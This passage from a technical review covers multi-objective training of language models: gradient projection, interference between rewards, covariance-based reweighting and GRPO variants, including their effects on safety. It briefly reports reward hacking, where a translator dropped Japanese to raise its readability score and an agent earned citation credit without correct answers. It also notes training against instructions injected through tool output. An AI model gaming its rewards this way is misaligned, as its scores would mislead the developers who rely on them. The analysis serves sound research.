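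*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that such orthogonality breaks down by itself. Fine-tuning may begin at right angles to the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the task loss bends its path towards them. If this bending acts like a constant acceleration a, the movement into a sensitive direction after time t is ½at². With curvature λ in that direction, the safety loss rises by

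½λ(½at²)² = λa²t⁴/8,

which matches the paper's finding that the loss grows with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the length of a run would multiply the damage by 16. The paper describes the effect as invisible to all existing defences. That seems too strong for SafeGrad, because a recomputed KL gradient grows as soon as the model moves into a sensitive direction.

The other limit is that projection may not protect prompts outside the sample. For a new prompt with safety gradient g_x, the first-order change in safety loss is −η(g_x · d). Making d orthogonal to g_s guarantees that this change is zero only if g_x is parallel to g_s. Projection protects even the sampled prompts only on average. Suppose two of them have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their mean is (1, 0), and the task gradient is (−1, 2). Projection turns the task gradient into (0, 2), and SafeGrad with ρ = 1 uses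 d = (1, 2). To first order, this lowers the safety loss on the first prompt by 3η and raises it on the second by η. If safety gradients lie in a few directions, such cases should be uncommon for plain refusals. They may be more frequent for a kind of harm that the trusted prompts do not cover.

### Several safety goals without an agreed priority

One-sided projection suits a company that fine-tunes on a customer's data, because most people would agree that safety should come before the customer's task. There is no similar agreement on whether honesty should come before privacy, or privacy before fairness.

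Suppose two safety goals, A and B, have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), which are equal in length and have a cosine of −0.6. If the developer protects A and projects B's gradient to remove the part that conflicts with A, the combined step is (1, 0.8), and the gains are 1 for A and 0.04 for B. Protecting B instead reverses these gains, while PCGrad gives each goal a gain of 0.64. The order of priority therefore decides nearly the whole outcome. When the gradients are equal in length, the unprotected goal gets worse once the cosine falls below about −0.62. Choosing the protected goal at random gives each goal an average gain of 0.52 in this example, but the averages are equal only because the gradients have the same length.

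One-sided projection carries over better when the developer wants to preserve several goals and improve only one. OGPSA does this without ranking the goals it protects. Its step d satisfies gᵢ · d = 0 for each protected goal i, and Sun and colleagues prove that d is the direction of steepest descent for the remaining objective among all directions that meet these conditions. Each protected goal rules out at most one direction out of billions, so a developer could protect many goals without restricting the update much. However, because OGPSA keeps the protected goals fixed, it also discards any part of the update that would have improved them. The sparse-autoencoder remedy for refusal described earlier has the same drawback.

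A goal also has to be among those the method is set to protect. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness, accuracy on SimpleQA recovered to just 1.9%, compared with 3.2% when they protected only truthfulness. Protecting both brought it to 3.4% and gave the model its best score on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Neither set of examples covered robustness to altered inputs. On a benchmark of this robustness, the original model scored 77.6%, the model trained with ordinary DPO 74.6% and the OGPSA model 74.1%.

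## Interference when the gradients do not conflict

Performance on an objective can decline during joint training even when its measured gradient rarely opposes the others. Lu and Jiang, who proposed the 15% test for interference, observed this in language models they trained with nine algorithms. Their objectives were mostly accuracy, clarity and brevity rather than safety, but developers use the same kind of training for safety.

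### Nine algorithms on the same problems

Five of the algorithms combine the rewards into one score: the plain weighted sum; a version that adjusts the weights during training; a Lagrangian method that sets limits on some objectives, as Safe RLHF does; smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which concentrates on the objective furthest from its target; and PAMA, which applies an idea like MGDA's to rewards. The other four are MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO.

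The main experiment used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and scored each answer with three rewards, each either 0 or 1. The accuracy reward required a correct final result. The clarity reward required the answer to show its steps and mark the result. The conciseness reward required the answer to be shorter than the average of all the answers the model had written so far in training, so this standard tightens as the answers get shorter.

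Lu and Jiang ran the nine algorithms and one of their own on three small models, and 19 of the 30 runs showed interference. Accuracy was the objective that declined in all 19, and 18 of them were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the weighted sum showed interference. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, MGDA had the largest drop in accuracy, 0.42 from its peak, despite its guarantee for exact gradients. MGDA's bias towards short gradients may be the reason, since a nearly satisfied objective has a short gradient.

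Reinforcement learning is unstable even with a single objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone. Length is in tokens.

| Training | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
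| All three, weighted sum | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak when trained alone and 0.141 when trained jointly, so instability explains less than half of the joint decline. Clarity does not seem to be the cause, because training for accuracy alone brought clarity to 0.893.

The answer lengths suggest a simpler explanation. At first, a model can shorten its answers by cutting padding without losing accuracy, but later it has to cut the working it needs to solve the problem. Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 as its answers shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650. On four other models of seven or eight billion parameters, answers shrank to about 100 tokens and accuracy fell, though only slightly on one. Shorter outputs were also worse on other tasks. As programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens, the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424.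 Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four and lost most of their content. Training with a conciseness reward that has a fixed length limit would test this explanation directly.

The cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly non-negative and drifted towards zero during training. If all of them had been non-negative, a small step along any weighted sum would have improved all three objectives on the training problems, because

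g₁ · (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃) ≥ w₁|g₁|².

So either the measurements missed a conflict, or the decline came from something the first-order rule leaves out. A missed conflict is plausible because minibatch noise also pulls measured cosines towards zero. Overfitting could also explain the decline. Lu and Jiang trained on only 300 problems and tested on 100, and they report accuracy only on the test problems. A model that had memorised the 300 training answers could still give them in a few words while failing on new problems.

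### The covariance law

To explain the declines, Lu and Jiang look at the answers a model might give instead of at its weights. Suppose the model gives answer y to a prompt with probability p(y), and let s(y) be the combined score of that answer. An idealised training step raises the average score while keeping the new probabilities close to the old ones. The best such step is

p⁺(y) = p(y) exp(ηs(y)) / Z,

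where η is the step size and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For small η, exp(ηs) is about 1 + ηs, and Z is about 1 + ηs̄, where s̄ is the average score. Therefore

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)].

Answers that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying by the reward r of one objective and adding over all answers gives the change in that objective's average reward:

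η (E[rs] − E[r]E[s]) = η Cov(r, s).

To first order, an objective therefore improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score and gets worse if the covariance is negative.

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a problem, each with probability 0.5. One is long and correct, the other short and wrong. The accuracy rewards are 1 and 0 and the conciseness rewards are 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on conciseness, the combined scores are 0.4 and 0.6. The covariance of accuracy with the score is

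0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05.

A step with η = 1 raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.55, so average accuracy falls by 0.05, as predicted. After ten such steps, the model gives the wrong answer 88% of the time, and the covariance has shrunk to −0.02 because the model rarely gives the correct answer. A covariance near zero can therefore mean that performance on an objective has already collapsed.

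For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per objective:

Cov(r₁, s) = w₁ Var(r₁) + w₂ Cov(r₁, r₂) + …

The first term is never negative, so only the other objectives can push the total below zero. This closely resembles the condition for harm from opposed gradients. If a model could set the probability of every answer independently, Cov(r₁, r₂) would be exactly the dot product of the two objectives' gradients after a standard rescaling, which measures steps by how much they change the answer probabilities. The correlation ρ of the rewards then takes the place of the cosine, and their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ take the place of the gradient lengths. With two objectives, the first gets worse when

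w₁σ₁ < −ρ w₂σ₂.

In the example, ρ is −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, so the condition is 0.2 < 0.3. The covariance law is thus the first-order rule applied to answers instead of weights. Checking it takes much less computation because it needs only the rewards of the sampled answers and no separate gradients.

The derivation assumes an idealised step, but most current algorithms clip their updates, excluding answers whose probability has already moved too far. Lu and Jiang proved that the law still holds if clipping removes little enough of the update. They also repeated the MATH-500 runs with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that clips. Interference occurred in 21 of the 30 runs, and 20 of those 21 were on the Qwen2.5 models.

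### Declines despite positive covariance

The law does not account for most of the declines that Lu and Jiang set out to explain. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of the training prompts had a negative covariance for any objective, yet accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 under the weighted sum. The pass rate of the programs also fell, although its average covariance was clearly positive, and the coverage of the summaries fell with an average covariance just above zero. The law best matched the results of an instruction-following test, where 42% of prompts had a negative covariance for helpfulness, although the average covariance was slightly positive. Average helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, but that average varied by 0.03 between runs, so the decline may not be real.

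Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the law being local, since it describes only one small step. Another reason may be that a network cannot change its answer to one prompt without affecting others. Suppose a model has a single parameter, which sets how often it gives a short answer to either of two problems, and the current rate is 0.5 for both. The easy problem comes out right whether the answer is short or long, but the hard one comes out right only if the answer is long. The score gives accuracy a weight of 0.55 and conciseness a weight of 0.45. The covariance of accuracy with the score is zero on the easy problem and 0.025 on the hard one, so the law predicts that accuracy will rise. But the easy problem's gradient favors short answers and has a size of 0.11, while the hard problem's gradient favors long answers and has a size of only 0.025, so the model switches to short answers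 and fails the hard problem.

In this example, the true gradients of accuracy and conciseness point in opposite directions, so measuring them accurately would reveal the conflict even though the covariances do not. If something similar happened on MATH-500, the measured cosines must have been too noisy to show it.

The law also cannot explain why the same training harmed Qwen2.5 and mostly spared Qwen3. For this, Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

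½|∇V|² ≥ μ(V* − V),

where V is the average combined score and V* is the best achievable one. If μ is positive, training cannot stall far from the best score. They derive a bound in which μ is larger when the model already gives the best answer a high probability, so a stronger starting model should be easier to train. This is an interesting idea, but they did not calculate μ for any model, because it would take too much computation. The condition also concerns only the total, which can rise smoothly while accuracy falls.

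### COVER

Lu and Jiang's own algorithm, COVER, uses covariance to adjust the weights of the objectives. After each update, it computes the covariance c between each objective's reward and the strength with which the update pushed each answer up or down. It keeps a running average c̄ and compares it with a target c*, which the developer sets. The objective's weight λ then becomes

λ exp(η_λ max(0, c* − c̄)),

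where η_λ is a learning rate. The weight rises while the covariance is below the target and otherwise stays the same. COVER never lowers a weight, but an objective's share of the total falls when the other weights rise.

On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a covariance target of 0.40 for accuracy reduced accuracy's drop from its peak from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance was normally between 0.05 and 0.16, and targets within that range made no difference. It could not reach targets of 0.20 or more, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, up to 74% of the total weight at the highest target. In the runs where COVER helped, it was therefore following a rising schedule more than responding to changes in the covariance.

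A fixed weight of 50% or 60% on accuracy might have done as well as COVER. Lu and Jiang report a comparison with fixed weights only for the instruction-following test. Weights fixed at COVER's averages scored lower than COVER on following instructions (0.676 versus 0.714) but higher on helpfulness (0.764 versus 0.729). COVER's gain on MATH-500 also depends on the high target. In another comparison, probably with a lower target, COVER ended at 0.353, slightly below the weighted sum.

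On the programming task, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but it again reduced conciseness. It did not help the summaries, whose coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps. By then, COVER had raised the weight on coverage only from 33% to 35% of the total. With a seven-billion-parameter model, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but higher targets did not reliably prevent a collapse.

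### What the experiments say about safety

One of the six datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, concerns safety, but the experiment on it provides almost no evidence about whether interference affects harmlessness. Lu and Jiang scored harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language, so polite instructions for making a weapon would count as harmless. The model scored 0.999 both before and after training. They measured helpfulness by word count, capped at 120 words.

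The run does expose a weakness in COVER. A reward that never varies has zero covariance with everything, and COVER treats zero covariance as a shortfall. The harmlessness reward was constant, so COVER raised its weight at every step, from a third of the total to 71%, although there was nothing to improve. This did no visible damage, since a constant reward does not affect which answers training favours.

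Safety rewards may often be nearly constant. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight sampled answers will contain one. In the other groups, the harmlessness reward is the same for every answer, so its covariance is zero. Changes on other prompts could then weaken the model's caution, and the covariances would not show it. Testing this would require a harmlessness score that measures whether the model complies with dangerous requests, and a starting model that sometimes complies.

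### Normalising each reward separately

Much of the recent work on interference changes the rewards and leaves the gradients alone. It builds on GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which samples several answers to each prompt. GRPO gives each answer the advantage

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are over the group. With several objectives, developers usually add the rewards first and then normalise the total.

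Adding the rewards without rescaling them lets the one that varies most dominate. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that the correlation between objective i's reward and the advantage is Cov(Rᵢ, R)/(σᵢσ), where R is the total reward and σᵢ and σ are the standard deviations of Rᵢ and R. The numerator is the same covariance as in Lu and Jiang's law. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training. If each reward is divided by its own standard deviation before the addition, both correlations are 0.71.

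In a translation experiment, they rewarded a Llama model for the accuracy and readability of its Japanese translations. Under GRPO, the model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. With separate normalisation, it kept translating, and a judge model preferred its translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO.

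In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) use the same separate normalisation and then rescale the summed advantages across the whole batch. They give another reason for normalising separately. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two rewards of 0 or 1. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the better answer earns one more reward than the other or two more. GDPO assigns −1.41 and 1.41 when the better answer earns two more, so it preserves the difference.

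GDPO cannot resolve a real disagreement between objectives. The paper presents an example as a case where GDPO keeps information that GRPO loses, with three answers that receive rewards of (1, 1, 0) for one objective and (0, 0, 1) for the other. All three answers have the same total reward, so GRPO's advantages are zero. But GDPO's advantages are also zero, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added.

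GDPO did better than GRPO in most of the paper's own tests, which covered tool use, mathematics and programming but not safety. Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO beat GRPO with summed rewards on science questions by 3.5 points on one model and 0.1 on another, but lost by 0.7 on a third. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other on programming tasks for three models, and that GDPO led by 1.6 points on the fourth.

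In Liu, Dong and colleagues' mathematics experiment, one reward was for correct answers and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct had a larger effect. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Over the limit |
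|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Always paid | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Always paid | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Paid if correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Paid if correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version improved on the starting model in both respects. The covariance law explains why such a condition helps. In the earlier example, the short wrong answer would no longer earn the conciseness reward, so its score would fall from 0.6 to 0 while the other answer's score stayed at 0.4. The covariance of accuracy with the score would rise from −0.05 to 0.1.

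Separate normalisation could help or harm safety. It would keep a helpfulness reward on a larger scale from outweighing the penalty for a rare harmful answer. But it would also magnify meaningless differences. If a classifier rates every answer in a group between 0.998 and 0.999, dividing by the standard deviation gives those differences as much influence as real differences in helpfulness.

### Other changes to GRPO

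Hu, Jing and colleagues tested a direct conflict between usefulness and security by training models to complete tasks with software tools while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the tools' output. The two goals had equally weighted rewards of 0 or 1. In the training environment, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's task success rate under attack from 31% to 80% and cut the rate of successful attacks from 11% to 0.3%. But on a different benchmark, the trained model completed only 30% of tasks when it was not under attack, down from 65% before training.

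Their method, CorrGRPO, completed 60% of those tasks. It divides the summed reward by a number based on the correlations between the rewards, which changes the length of each prompt's gradient but not its direction. With rewards of 0 or 1, this will often shrink the advantages by about half or more. The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps its original size, so part of the gain may come from staying closer to that model. Running GRPO with smaller advantages would test this.

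Liang and colleagues object that all these methods still merge the rewards into one update. Their alternative, PRISM, learns a separate prefix for each reward, which is a short sequence of trainable inputs that steers the model towards that goal. It learns another prefix for undesirable answers. PRISM combines the predictions from these prefixes when the model writes, so a user can change the balance between goals without retraining. They report that it did better than the other reinforcement learning methods on helpfulness and safety. However, the prefixes for the goals share one network, so their gradients can still conflict in its weights. The paper also overstates one of its headline gains, reporting a lead of 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B when the individual scores average to a lead of 2.6.

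In *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick out and explain terms in product descriptions for an online shop. They report that several measures collapsed late in training under both GRPO and GDPO. Their method adds a form of gradient projection that builds perpendicular directions from the objectives' gradients, in order of priority, and expresses the summed gradient in terms of them. As published, this step leaves the sum unchanged, because the sum already lies in the space that those directions span. Any benefit must come from the other parts of the method, which include limits on how far an update can go in each direction.

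### How developers report combining rewards

Published accounts of training from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe combining the rewards before computing any gradient, and the weighted sum remains common. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) gives four rewards comparable weights so that none dominates, although according to Ichihara and colleagues, equal weights give equal influence only if the rewards vary equally. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with an equally weighted sum of politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. All four scores rose on models of three sizes, and safety on the smallest went from 0.42 to 0.70. They used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so the gains may be overstated, but the plain sum caused no visible interference.

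A good weight can be hard to find. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains therapy chatbots with a penalty for unsafe answers and tests four weights for it. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 without the penalty and 0.13 at the chosen weight of 0.1. Weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early on and destabilised training.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate approach in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*. While training LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, they normalised the rewards and decorrelated them before adding them up. They report better instruction following and writing, with reasoning and programming about as good as under other methods.

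When a reward is the sum of several components, a model can also earn credit for each one separately. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an agent, reports that the model could earn points for citing evidence whether or not its answer was correct. The account concludes that such a reward describes a good agent but does not require the model to be one.

OpenAI avoided this problem in GPT-5 by multiplying the rewards. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give the reward for an answer as

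r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a fully helpful but clearly unsafe answer has h = 1 and s = 0, and a refusal has h = 0.2 and s = 1. A weighted sum with 0.6 on helpfulness scores them 0.6 and 0.52, so training would favour the unsafe answer. The product scores them 0 and 0.2, and no choice of weights can reverse that order.

The protection is weaker for borderline answers, since one with h = 1 and s = 0.5 scores 0.5 and beats the refusal. A refusal with no helpfulness would score zero, the same as a dangerous answer, so training would not favor the refusal. OpenAI's helpfulness score therefore also gives credit for explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

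In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the new method made the model more helpful and safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about equally safe on plainly malicious ones. But the two models were also trained on different example answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplying the rewards.

Another option is to apply each reward to different prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to harmless prompts for completing the task, and found this more effective than using one preference reward for everything. No answer is then scored on both goals, but training for one can still interfere with the other through the shared weights, as when refusal spreads to harmless requests. Covariances calculated prompt by prompt would not reveal this interference.
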